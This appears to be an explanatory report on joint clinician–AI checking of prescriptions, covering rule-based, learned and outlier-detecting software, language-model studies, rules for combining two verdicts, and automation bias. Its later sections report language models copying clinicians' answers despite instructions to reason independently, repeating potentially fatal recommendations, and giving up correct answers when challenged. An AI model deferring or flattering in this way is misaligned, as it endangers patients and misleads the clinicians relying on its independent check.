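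Accepting a prefilled dose also takes less effort than acting on an alert, so a busy doctor who just clicks through will override the alert but accept the dose. If the software used the woman's reported eGFR of 53 and filled in 20 mg of rivaroxaban, a doctor who signed the order would raise the acceptance rate and put her on a higher dose than the label recommends for her. Someone would have to check a sample of the accepted orders against the patients' records to learn whether the prefilled doses were correct.

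### Scores that learn from past prescriptions

Rules catch only the problems that someone thought to write down. A learned score is instead based on patterns in past prescriptions. In supervised learning, people first label those prescriptions, for instance by recording which orders a pharmacist questioned, and the software looks for patterns that separate those orders from the rest.

*Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* describes a French system, built by Corny and colleagues, that combines supervised learning with rules. They trained it on 133,179 orders for 10,716 patients, using 25 features of the patients and their prescriptions. For each patient, the system estimates the probability that the current set of orders needs a pharmacist's review. The pharmacist then works down the list from the highest probability. The system only ranks the patients, so the pharmacist still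 has to find the problem.

To test the ranking, a pharmacist reviewed 3,364 orders for 412 patients. The researchers measured how often the system scored a patient who needed an intervention above one who did not. This measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. The hybrid system had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the existing alerts.

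Ranking saves time only if pharmacists stop somewhere on the list, and patients below that point get no review. In a later French evaluation of the approach, the hospital could leave 55% of prescriptions unreviewed. Among the prescriptions that pharmacists checked, 2.8% of the low-scoring ones (3 of 107) had severe problems, compared with 15.3% of the high-scoring ones. The tool could not have detected the problem in two of those three.

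*A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, September 2026) describes a newer version of the idea, for anticoagulants at three South Korean hospitals. Every hour, the software collects new prescriptions and applies 44 rules about the patient and 1,129 rules about interactions. A prescription that breaks any rule gets a risk of 1, the maximum. Every other prescription gets a probability from a model trained on 75,200 earlier prescriptions, 812 of which pharmacists had questioned. Pharmacists see the flagged prescriptions on a dashboard, along with the rule or probability behind each flag.

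The software also has to infer why the patient takes the drug. If the record contains a recent clot, the software treats that as the reason. If the order is orthopaedic and was placed around the time of an operation, it treats the reason as clot prevention. For all other patients, it assumes atrial fibrillation. These inferences matched the pharmacists' records for 252 of 284 prescriptions (88.7%). When an inference is wrong, the software may apply the wrong dose rule and flag a correct dose.

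Over the four test periods, the system flagged 522 of 1,880 prescriptions (28%). Reviewing pharmacists decided that 120 prescriptions needed action, and the system had flagged all of them. A pharmacist would open four to five flagged prescriptions to find one that needed action, compared with about 36 in the Mayo Clinic study. This is partly because errors were about three times as common in these anticoagulant prescriptions.

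The perfect detection rate is uncertain because each test lasted only one to five days. The first hospital's test included just 12 prescriptions that needed action, so the true sensitivity there could be as low as 73.5%. Jeong and colleagues also report that 13% of the alerts in the pilot were technically wrong, for reasons that included outdated laboratory results and miscalculated treatment lengths. At one of the other hospitals, missing laboratory results probably caused the learned model to flag more prescriptions.

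A supervised score learns which orders pharmacists questioned, so it is limited by their judgement, which varies. *Validity of a clinical decision rule based alert system* (2013) reports that pharmacists at one French hospital differed substantially in how they reviewed orders. The researchers had to hold training sessions to standardise the reviews before comparing them with kidney-dose alerts. A model trained at such a hospital would learn its pharmacists' habits, including any tendency to miss certain problems.

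### Searching for unusual orders

Software can avoid the need for labels by looking for orders that are merely unusual. Hogue, Chen and colleagues tried this at a mother-and-child hospital in Montréal in *Comparison of pharmacist evaluation of medication orders with predictions* (2020). They trained a neural network on about 2.8 million past orders. The network compresses a patient's drug list into a short code, then tries to rebuild the list from it. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar combinations less accurately, so a large error suggests an unusual list. The software scores each drug by how well the network rebuilds it. To score the whole list, known as the patient's profile, it encodes the rebuilt list and compares the new code with the original.

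Between April and August 2020, 25 pharmacists rated orders as typical or atypical before they saw the software's predictions. The table includes the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with sensitivity: F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity). A perfect score is 1.

| | Single orders | Whole profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Number rated | 12,471 | 1,356 |
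| Atypical, according to pharmacists | 5.1% | 19.2% |
| Atypical, according to software | 3.8% | 29.2% |
| Precision | 35% | 49% |
| Sensitivity | 26% | 75% |
| F1 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

The software did better on profiles than on individual orders partly because the task was easier. A profile counted as atypical if even one of its orders was atypical, so the software could flag a profile correctly without identifying the right drug. Atypical profiles were also almost four times as common as atypical orders, which raises precision, and the software flagged a much larger share of profiles, which raises sensitivity.

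The odds ratio depends less on these differences, and it is almost the same for orders and profiles. The odds of a flag were about 13.5 times as high for an atypical order as for a typical one, and about 13.1 times as high for an atypical profile as for a typical one. The profile score is therefore a reasonable way to choose which patient to look at first, but it isn't clearly better than the order predictions at separating atypical from typical. The pharmacist also still has to find the unusual drug in the profile, which may be why 9 of the 15 pharmacists in the focus groups preferred the predictions for single orders.

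The F1 score rose to 0.75 after the pharmacists saw the profile predictions and could say whether they agreed. The predictions may have helped them notice something they had missed, or they may have deferred to the software, which would be automation bias.

This detector could not have caught the woman's rivaroxaban dose, because its network received the name and form of each drug but not the dose, route or frequency. Adding the dose would not solve the whole problem, because how common an order is isn't a reliable sign of whether it is right. If most doctors at a hospital chose rivaroxaban doses from the laboratory's eGFR, 20 mg would look normal for her. For this reason, Hogue and colleagues advise against using the model alone and suggest combining it with rules.

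MedAware, a commercial system that also looks for outliers, raises far fewer alerts than most rule-based software. In one hospital study cited in *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions*, it produced 282 alerts from 78,017 prescriptions (0.4%), and doctors changed or stopped 135 of the flagged prescriptions. AHRQ PSNet's *Using a machine learning system to identify and prevent medication prescribing errors* summarises a separate retrospective study, in which 79.7% of the reviewed alerts were judged clinically valid. The existing rule-based system would not have produced 68.2% of the alerts. These results are good for precision, but they don't show how many problems MedAware missed.

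### Language models

A language model can use information that the other two kinds of software usually can't, such as a typed instruction to take half a tablet or a note that the patient has stopped eating. It can also explain why it flagged a prescription and propose a different drug. However, nobody can list in advance what it will flag.

In autumn 2023, Chase, Most and colleagues gave seven intensive care cases to four models and asked for a complete drug plan for each (*Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, 2025). Seven critical care pharmacists then rated each plan. They found a life-threatening recommendation in 16.3% of ratings for GPT-4 and 57.1% for Claude-2, with GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 in between. One model proposed 250 mL of a concentrated salt solution that clinicians typically give in 30 mL doses. Those models are now three years old, and writing a plan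 is a different task from checking someone else's.

Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested something much closer to joint approval in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*. They wrote 40 patient cases across 16 specialties, based on errors their Singapore hospital had recorded, with 91 prescribing errors in them. The patients had a median of 13 medication orders, and 16 of the 40 had moderate to severe kidney disease. A panel of senior pharmacists and physicians set the answer key and judged that 29 of the errors could cause serious harm.

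The researchers first compared five models. Each answered questions about every drug, such as whether the patient had a reason to take it, and then wrote a structured note with recommendations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, did best, correctly handling 51% of the errors. Gemini Flash did worst, at 16%. Giving the models passages from the hospital's drug guides helped the other four, but Claude's score fell to 49%. The team therefore used Claude without the guides.

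Six pharmacists then reviewed seven or eight cases without the model and another seven or eight with its notes, at least a day apart and in random order. They had 90 minutes for each set. An answer counted as correct only if it identified the problem and the drug, proposed an acceptable action and posed no significant risk to the patient.

| | Model alone | Pharmacist alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
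| Accuracy | 51% | 46% | 61% |
| Precision | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| F1, from the formula | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Serious errors found | 52% | about 44% | 66% |

"Accuracy" here is the share of planted errors that the reviewer handled correctly, so it is closer to sensitivity and does not count false stops. Precision does count them, and even when the pharmacist and model worked together, about 43 of every 100 problems they reported were not in the answer key. The cases also averaged more than two errors each, whereas most orders on a real ward are sound, so a reviewer there would have many more chances to raise a false stop.

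The paper gives conflicting F1 scores, though pharmacist and model together score higher than pharmacists alone in both versions. The abstract reports 0.59 for the combination, while the results section reports 0.49 for the combination and 0.45 for pharmacists alone. Applying the paper's formula to its average precision and sensitivity gives 0.59 for the combination and 0.49 for pharmacists alone, as in the table. The lower scores in the results section could be averages of separate scores for each pharmacist or case, or a mistake.

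The improvement from 46% to 61% would matter a great deal if it were real, but a study of six pharmacists was too small to show whether it was. The difference between the three ways of working was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so gaps at least this large would appear about 38% of the time by chance if all three were equally good. Results varied widely, with standard deviations of 21 percentage points for pharmacists alone and 18 for pharmacists with the model.

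The pharmacists did worse with the model in only one category, inappropriate doses, where their accuracy fell from 52% to 43%. The woman's rivaroxaban would belong in this category. Ong and colleagues suggest that the model's general training data did not match local dosing practice, and they point to earlier research in which wrong AI predictions made radiologists less accurate. That explanation is plausible, but the pharmacists saw different cases with and without the model, so the study can't show whether the model's advice led anyone to abandon a correct dose. So few pharmacists took part that the drop could also be chance.

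### Tests of newer systems

Newer tests have more questions but leave out parts of the task. *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025) compared language models with clinical pharmacists of different levels on 100 questions. The underlying benchmark, RxBench, covers drugs that are unsuitable for patients with significant kidney impairment. Sixty-one of the questions supply a list of possible answers, whereas a pharmacist with a real chart has no such list and has to notice the problem before choosing what to do about it.

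*Retrieval-Augmented Generative AI Versus Human-Curated Expert Systems in Drug-Drug Interaction Screening* (2026) compared how ClinicalKey AI and Lexidrug screened 280 drug pairs for interactions. ClinicalKey AI, a commercial tool from the publisher Elsevier, searches medical literature and uses a language model to write answers. Lexidrug is a database that human editors maintain. The two tools gave the same type of interaction mechanism for more than 99% of the pairs, but their recommendations differed. ClinicalKey AI recommended avoiding 174 of the combinations, compared with 110 for Lexidrug, and modifying treatment for 32, compared with 108.

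The gap was widest for certain cancer drugs that need stomach acid to be absorbed. Acid-suppressing medicines can cut absorption by 40% to 60%, and ClinicalKey AI often recommended avoiding the combination. Avoiding it protects the cancer treatment, but can leave a patient with untreated stomach symptoms or a less effective cancer drug. If this advice appeared as an automatic alert, it would add to the false stops that doctors already override.

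Lexidrug is an imperfect standard because interaction databases often disagree, and some of the stricter advice may reflect newer research. ClinicalKey AI's confidence labels are harder to defend. It rated the evidence as "high" for 85% of the pairs, while Lexidrug did so for 23.5%. The researchers suspect that the tool rates evidence as strong when it comes from a detailed article in a respected journal, even if the article describes only a few patients. ClinicalKey AI also offered an alternative drug for 278 pairs, compared with 150 for Lexidrug, but the study did not check whether the alternatives were safe.

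The researchers' standard question to ClinicalKey AI named the two drugs but gave no age, dose, diagnosis or kidney function. For rivaroxaban and erythromycin, the answer depends on kidney function. The study therefore tests knowledge of drug pairs but not kidney dosing. To test kidney dosing, researchers would have to give the model the woman's age, weight, creatinine and diagnosis, and mark both its dose and its warning.

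## How two verdicts become one decision

A clinician and an AI system that check the same prescription will sometimes disagree, so a hospital needs a rule for turning two verdicts into one decision. The either-can-block rule lets a prescription go ahead only if both approve it. The both-must-block rule stops a prescription only if both object. Doctors face the same choice when they combine two medical tests, where a positive test corresponds to an objection. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) explains that in that field the either-can-block rule is called "believe the positive" and the both-must-block rule is called "believe the negative".

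### What each rule catches and stops

Let Se₁ and Sp₁ be the clinician's sensitivity and specificity, and Se₂ and Sp₂ the AI's. Suppose for now that their errors are independent, so the AI is as likely to miss a problem the clinician missed as one the clinician caught.

Either-can-block misses a flawed prescription only when both checkers miss it, which has a probability of (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂). It passes a sound prescription only when both approve. Therefore:

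- sensitivity = 1 − (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂)
- specificity = Sp₁ × Sp₂

Both-must-block catches a flawed prescription only when both checkers object, and it makes a false stop only when both object to a sound one:

- sensitivity = Se₁ × Se₂
- specificity = 1 − (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)

In an illustrative set of 1,000 prescriptions, 50 are flawed. The clinician has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, and the AI has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. Working alone, the clinician would catch 35 flawed prescriptions and wrongly stop about 48 sound ones.

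Under either-can-block, the AI catches 12 (80%) of the 15 flawed prescriptions that the clinician missed, bringing the total caught to 47. But both checkers approve only 85.5% of the 950 sound prescriptions, so the rule wrongly stops about 138. Under both-must-block, the clinician's objection counts only if the AI also objects. That leaves 28 of the clinician's 35 correct objections and about 5 of the 48 mistaken ones.

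Compared with the clinician alone, either-can-block makes 7.5 extra false stops for each extra flawed prescription it catches. That is a good trade for an anticoagulant overdose but a poor one for a duplicate laxative, so a hospital could reasonably use different rules for different drugs. The trade gets worse when errors are rarer. If about 2% of orders were flawed, as in the Mayo Clinic study, the same two checkers would make about 19 extra false stops for each extra catch.

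### When both checkers miss the same problems

Independence is a common assumption in medical testing, partly because it keeps the mathematics simple. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* adds that manufacturers typically don't report how the results of different tests depend on each other.

If the checkers tend to miss the same problems, the formulas need an extra term, the covariance. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an intestinal disease in sheep, sets out both rules in this form. The covariance of the misses is:

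c = ρ × √(Se₁(1 − Se₁) × Se₂(1 − Se₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the clinician's misses and the AI's, and it equals 0 when they are independent. The sensitivities become:

- either-can-block: 1 − (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂) − c
- both-must-block: Se₁ × Se₂ + c

False stops have a separate correlation and covariance. The covariance formula is the same, with the specificities in place of the sensitivities. This covariance raises the specificity of either-can-block and lowers that of both-must-block by the same amount.

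If the clinician's and the AI's misses correlate at 0.5 in the example, c is 0.5 × √(0.21 × 0.16), or about 0.092. The sensitivity of the either-can-block rule falls from 0.94 to about 0.85, so it catches 42 flawed prescriptions instead of 47. Of the 15 that the clinician misses, the AI catches only about 7. The table shows the effect when both misses and false stops correlate at 0.5.

| | Flawed prescriptions caught, independent | Caught, correlation 0.5 | False stops, independent | False stops, correlation 0.5 |
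|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 35 | 35 | 48 | 48 |
| AI alone | 40 | 40 | 95 | 95 |
| Either-can-block | 47 | 42 | 138 | 107 |
| Both-must-block | 28 | 33 | 5 | 36 |

With these sensitivities, the correlation between the AI's and the clinician's misses cannot exceed about 0.76. At that limit, the AI catches every flawed prescription the clinician catches, so the either-can-block rule catches 40 and the clinician adds only false stops.

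The errors of real tests can overlap this much. Fanshawe and colleagues describe patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test detected 9 of 10 cancers. If the errors had been independent, the second test would have raised the detection rate from 90% to 99%. Instead, it missed the same cancer and produced 48 new false positives among 1,299 patients without cancer. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate, but one would expect a repeated test to miss some of the same cancers.

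Results from different tests can be correlated too. *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (2026) examined two ultrasound markers under a rule that both must be positive. The rule's estimated sensitivity was 12% when the markers were assumed to be independent and 28% under a model that allowed for correlation.

The closest evidence on how human and AI judgments correlate comes from breast screening. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared radiologists' assessments with AI scores in three sets of mammograms. The correlations were 0.40 to 0.67 for cancers and 0.07 to 0.29 for healthy patients. The formula above uses the correlation between misses, so these correlations between scores can't be used in it directly.

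The pattern still weakens the either-can-block rule, which catches fewer flawed prescriptions when misses overlap and makes fewer false stops only when false stops overlap. If misses correlated at 0.5 in the prescribing example and false stops were independent, the rule would catch 42 flawed prescriptions and still make 138 false stops. It would then add about 12 false stops for each extra catch, instead of 7.5.

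The same pattern favours both-must-block. Mastrianni and colleagues recalculated the Swedish mammogram results, counting a patient as positive only if both the radiologist and the AI gave a positive verdict. They set the AI to object so readily that it cleared only about half of the healthy patients. Specificity rose by 4 to 7 percentage points across breast-density groups, and sensitivity fell by at most 0.2 points. The calculation assumes that radiologists would judge the remaining images as before. It suggests that both-must-block can be safe if the AI clears only the easy cases, although nobody has shown that this holds for prescriptions.

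In the Singapore prescribing study by Ong and colleagues, pharmacist and model together handled 61% of the errors correctly. They would have handled about 74% correctly if their misses had been independent and the pharmacists had accepted every correct suggestion. Overlapping misses could explain the gap, but so could pharmacists rejecting good suggestions.

### Why the same problems escape both

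An incomplete record is the simplest cause of shared misses. If the 82-year-old woman's medication list leaves out the erythromycin, the clinician and the AI will both approve her rivaroxaban without a warning. Suppose that missing drugs make five of the 50 flawed prescriptions in the example look sound, so both checkers miss them. Even if their other misses are independent and their overall sensitivities stay the same, either-can-block catches about 44 instead of 47, equivalent to a correlation of 0.34 between their misses. A better AI could not catch more than 45 from the same record, so the hospital would gain more from fixing the medication list.

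A shared method has a similar effect, as when both checkers judge the woman's rivaroxaban dose by the laboratory's eGFR, or when the software has learned from pharmacists' past decisions. Checkers who lack the same information can also both make a false stop, for instance if neither knows why a child needs a high dose of potassium.

Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to choosing the AI. In the example, a system that catches 70% of flawed prescriptions but misses them independently of the clinician would bring the either-can-block total to about 45 or 46. The more accurate system brings it to only 42 because its misses are correlated with the clinician's.

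Hospitals could also mistake correlated errors for good teamwork. If the errors are independent, the two checkers in the example disagree on 152 of the 1,000 prescriptions and both approve 3 flawed ones. With correlations of 0.5, they disagree on only 81 but both approve about 8 flawed ones. To tell the difference, a hospital has to record both verdicts on the same prescriptions and audit some of those that both checkers approved.

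### Who looks first

Errors also become correlated when one checker sees the other's answer. The surest protection is for the clinician and the AI to review the prescription separately and then compare verdicts. This is easier with software than with a second person, because the software can hide its verdict until the clinician decides. The pharmacists in the Montréal study rated orders before seeing the predictions. But the clinician then has to review every order in full, so the AI saves little time.

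There is little direct evidence on this arrangement. In *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote separate opinions in different specialist roles and then conferred on a joint report. The joint reports scored higher than the main specialist's first opinion on all five criteria that applied to both. But no clinician took part, and one model played all the roles in each case, so the opinions probably shared many blind spots.

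Clinicians who see the AI's verdict first may review faster, but the verdict can anchor their judgment. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned correct estimates at a rate of about 7%, and the experts gave the AI's figure more weight when time was short.

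Having the clinician decide first keeps the AI from influencing the clinician's judgment, but that judgment may then influence the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared clinician-first and AI-first orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 US doctors in late 2024 and early 2025. The doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered first, then pasted their answers into the system along with the case.

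| | AI first | Clinician first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses | 3% | 48% |

Doctors without the AI scored 75%, so both orders helped. The 3-point difference between the orders could easily be due to chance (95% CI −1.7 to 7.6), and so could the difference in time. But the AI-first group scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts most like a prescribing decision.

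The last row of the table comes from a later analysis of only 58 cases, but the gap is large. The AI apparently copied the doctors' answers even though it was instructed to disregard them. A hospital that treated such agreement as a second opinion would often count the doctor's view twice.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied this copying in more detail. They gave 61 published diagnostic cases to 21 configurations of eight models from 2024 and 2025. Each model analysed a case alone, then again after seeing a clinician's reasoning, with instructions to do its own analysis. After seeing expert reasoning, the models repeated at least three of the clinician's recommended next steps in 54% of runs, up from 20% when they worked alone. They also included the correct diagnosis more often, by 20 percentage points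 on average, partly because they could copy it from the clinician.

When the clinician's reasoning left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often than when they worked alone. Over 20 runs per case, GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the clinician's potentially fatal recommendations at least once, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting. Safety therefore depended heavily on the model, and newer models may do better or worse.

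Lopez and colleagues found two simple measures that helped. Adding a statement that the clinician was unsure restored most of the lost accuracy in the three models they tested. They also tried keeping only the recommendations that a model repeated in more than half of its runs. On average, this cut the share of potentially fatal recommendations that got through from 32% to 5%, while retaining 73% of the helpful ones. For models that conform easily, they advise getting the AI's answer before showing it the clinician's.

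That advice is harder to follow in prescribing, because the order already contains the clinician's answer. One solution would be to give the AI the patient's record without the new order. For the woman with atrial fibrillation, the AI would choose a rivaroxaban dose from her age, weight, creatinine and diagnosis before it saw the doctor's order for 20 mg. The system would save the AI's answer and compare it with the order. Neither study tested this, but it would at least show whether the AI had reached the same dose by itself.

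### What happens to double-checks between people

Hospitals have long asked two nurses to check high-risk drugs before giving them. In an independent double-check, each nurse checks the drug, dose and patient separately. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, for example by naming the drug.

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised simulation trial from March 2026, tested independent checks under favourable conditions. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals prepared doses with planted errors, sometimes alone and sometimes in pairs. Single nurses caught 66.3% of the errors and pairs caught 77.7%. If the two nurses' misses had been fully independent, pairs would have caught 88.6%. By the formula above, the shortfall corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49 between their misses, almost the same as in the prescribing example.

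Some nurses also tried less hard in pairs, so shared blind spots are not the only explanation. Those with under five years' experience caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first checker in a pair. Double-checking brought this group no significant benefit, while experienced nurses improved from 63.2% to 82.5%. It added about five minutes for each set of medicines. A pharmacist who expects software to catch mistakes might try less hard too, though the trial did not test that.

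On real wards, double-checks are often not independent. At a Sydney children's hospital in 2016, observers watched nurses give 3,563 doses for which hospital policy required an independent double-check. Nurses did only 36 of the checks (1%) independently, and 92.5% were primed, meaning that one nurse gave the other information that could influence the check. The error rate was almost the same whether nurses completed the double-check (72 errors per 100 doses) or not (71). When nurses double-checked a dose voluntarily, errors were less common than with a single check (29 compared with 37 per 100). Nurses may have checked these doses more carefully because they had a reason to check, but differences between the doses could also explain the result.

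*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes how this happens, drawing on observations and interviews in children's units. The units required two signatures, and staff who were short of time used primed checks to get them quickly. Some nurses also saw no point in repeating a check on a familiar drug. One said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

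*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found similar pressures, including interruptions, heavy workloads and a lack of available second nurses. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode audits improved compliance in some studies. But researchers often measure compliance by whether someone recorded a second check, and a signature can't show that the check was independent.

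*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence that double-checking is more effective than single-checking. Only three reported whether and how they separated independent checks from primed ones, so the review provides little evidence about how well truly independent checks work.

An AI doesn't get interrupted or need to find a free colleague, so its part of a joint check is easier to keep independent. The clinician's part is as easily compromised as a nurse's. Hiding the AI's verdict until the clinician decides would prevent the clinician from copying it, but a busy clinician could still approve the order without reading it.

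### Settling a disagreement

After an objection, a hospital can still let the prescriber decide, have a pharmacist call the prescriber, or ask a second clinician to review the case. If their errors are independent, the clinician and AI in the example disagree on 152 prescriptions, of which only 19 are flawed. The table compares three ways of handling these disagreements, assuming that the second clinician is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors.

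| What happens after a disagreement | Flawed prescriptions caught | False stops | Extra reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first clinician's verdict always stands | 35 | 48 | 0 |
| Any objection stops the prescription | 47 | 138 | 0 |
| A second clinician decides | 41 | 11 | 152 |

Letting the prescriber decide is the quickest option, but it adds safety only if the prescriber sometimes changes the order. Otherwise, joint approval is still a single check. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who went first could revise their answers after seeing the AI's. Their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The system also showed them a table of agreements and disagreements with a short critique of each diagnosis, which gives a prescriber more information than a bare warning. It left the table out in 10% of the clinician-first cases.

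A call from the pharmacist takes up both the pharmacist's and the doctor's time, but it can reveal facts that can't be learned from any rule for combining verdicts, such as why the doctor chose erythromycin for the woman on rivaroxaban. The pharmacist's view is no longer independent once they have heard the doctor's reasons, so it helps to record that view before the call.

Sending disputed cases to a second clinician gives the best balance in the table, but the result depends on the assumptions. Disputed cases are probably harder than average, so the second clinician may be less accurate on them. If the first clinician's and the AI's errors also correlate at 0.5, this method catches about 39 flawed prescriptions and makes about 39 false stops. It can't catch flawed prescriptions that both the first clinician and the AI approved, because only disputed cases go to the second clinician.

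If each disagreement takes five minutes to settle, the 152 disagreements would take almost 13 hours. Checking all 1,000 prescriptions would take less than three hours at the Mayo Clinic pharmacists' median of 10 seconds per order. A hospital could reserve the second clinician for dangerous drugs, or for cases in which the AI is confident, provided that its confidence is reliable.

Asking the AI to reconsider is faster, but it is a poor way to find out who is right. Lopez and colleagues had a simulated clinician argue with each model about its diagnosis. GPT-4o changed a wrong answer to the right one in 100% of runs, but it also gave up a right answer for a plausible wrong one in 97%. A prescriber therefore learns almost nothing about a prescription when a model like GPT-4o withdraws its objection. GPT-5's reasoning versions rejected most challenges, accepting about 27% of correct ones and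 6% to 7% of wrong ones.

Every method also needs a default for when nobody answers. Letting the prescription go ahead, as the Shanghai hospital's system does after 30 seconds, avoids delay but leaves the decision with the prescriber. Holding the prescription gives the pharmacist time to review it but can leave a patient without an anticoagulant. The safer default therefore depends on the drug and how soon the next dose is due.

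## What clinicians do with right and wrong advice

A clinician who sees the AI's verdict may catch more problems when it is right and fewer when it is wrong. The formulas for combining two verdicts leave out this effect because they treat the clinician's accuracy as fixed. Researchers divide the errors caused by wrong advice into errors of omission, in which the clinician misses a problem because the software raised no alert, and errors of commission, in which the clinician follows a wrong alert or recommendation.

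Either kind of error could harm the 82-year-old woman on rivaroxaban. Software that used her reported eGFR of 53 would raise no alert about her 20 mg dose, and a doctor who took that as approval would make an error of omission. Stopping her anticoagulant because of a false alert would be an error of commission, and it could leave her unprotected against a stroke.

### Right alerts, wrong alerts and no alerts

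*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reported the first experiment on automation bias with prescribing alerts. In the experiment, 120 students in the final two years of Australian medical degrees each received nine patient cases on a simulated prescribing system. Each case listed three or eight drugs to prescribe, one of which was clearly dangerous for that patient while the others were safe.

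In three of the cases, the software raised an alert only for the dangerous drug. In another three, it missed the dangerous drug and raised a false alert for a safe one. In the remaining three, it was switched off. The researchers warned the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to check against the system's built-in drug reference.

Compared with no support, correct support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, from 320 to 132. Incorrect support raised them by 86.6%, to 597. These totals include unrelated slips, such as copying mistakes, and come from slightly different numbers of cases. The rates for each kind of error are more informative:

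| Software | Students prescribed the dangerous drug | Students left out a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

There were about 57 errors per 100 cases without software, 14 with correct support and 142 with incorrect support. If those rates held, software would reduce errors overall as long as it gave incorrect support in fewer than about a third of cases, which is a strong argument for using alerts. But the rates might not hold, because earlier research cited by Lyell and colleagues found that people rely more on automation when it is usually right.

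The experiment also can't show how much of the harm came from the missing alerts alone. Every case with a missing alert also had a false one, and a student who had just dealt with the false alert may have assumed the software had found the problem.

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), a later analysis of the same experiment, found that students who opened the drug reference spent 34% of their time reading it when the software was off, 27% with incorrect support and 18% with correct support. Students who skipped the relevant page generally made more errors. But with incorrect support, 46% of those who opened the right page still missed the dangerous drug, and 45.9% still followed the false alert. A record that a clinician opened the reference is therefore not proof that they took in the information.

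Clinicians make errors of commission with real patients too. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants. A dose check would not catch such a prescription, because the dose would be correct for the diagnosis in the record.

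### Extreme doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Students have little experience to weigh against a computer's advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive care doctors in a room with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, for a total of 228 trials.

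For each patient, the doctor chose an hourly dose of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctor then saw an AI recommendation and chose again. Finally, the researchers asked whether the doctor would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The researchers had invented the recommendations, and each doctor saw four safe ones and two unsafe ones.

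Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if requests for senior help count as stops, on the assumption that a senior colleague would have rejected the advice. This count is generous because doctors asked for help in 40% of trials before they had seen any advice. The difference between 83% and 92% could also be due to chance.

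If only 1% of recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved the same way, they would stop about 8 unsafe and 287 safe recommendations in every 1,000. Not all of the 287 decisions to stop a safe recommendation would be mistakes, because nobody knows the best doses for a given patient with sepsis, and the doctors' own first choices varied widely. Still, a hospital would have to find time to resolve all these disagreements.

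The unsafe recommendations were extreme doses, such as a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this could make doctors look better at stopping unsafe advice than they are. An intensive care doctor can recognise such a dose at a glance, whereas 20 mg of rivaroxaban is a normal dose, and someone has to calculate the woman's creatinine clearance to see that it is wrong for her. The 83% is therefore weak evidence of how doctors handle borderline prescriptions. It is also worrying, because doctors under no time pressure let 13 of 76 extreme recommendations through.

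Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors suggest another weakness. These doctors looked at the AI's screen 37% more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice, but they didn't look back at the chart or monitor any more often. Doctors may be able to reject an absurd dose by rereading the recommendation, but they can only spot a borderline error by checking the patient's record.

### How far advice moves a dose

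A doctor can also reject a recommendation and still move towards it. Festor and colleagues measured this with a formula they credit to Yaniv and colleagues, usually called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final dose − initial dose) ÷ (advised dose − initial dose)

Suppose a doctor plans to give fluid at 100 mL an hour, the AI recommends 200, and the doctor settles on 150. The doctor moved 50 of the 100 mL an hour toward the recommendation, so the weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if the doctor ignored the advice and 1 if the doctor adopted it fully.

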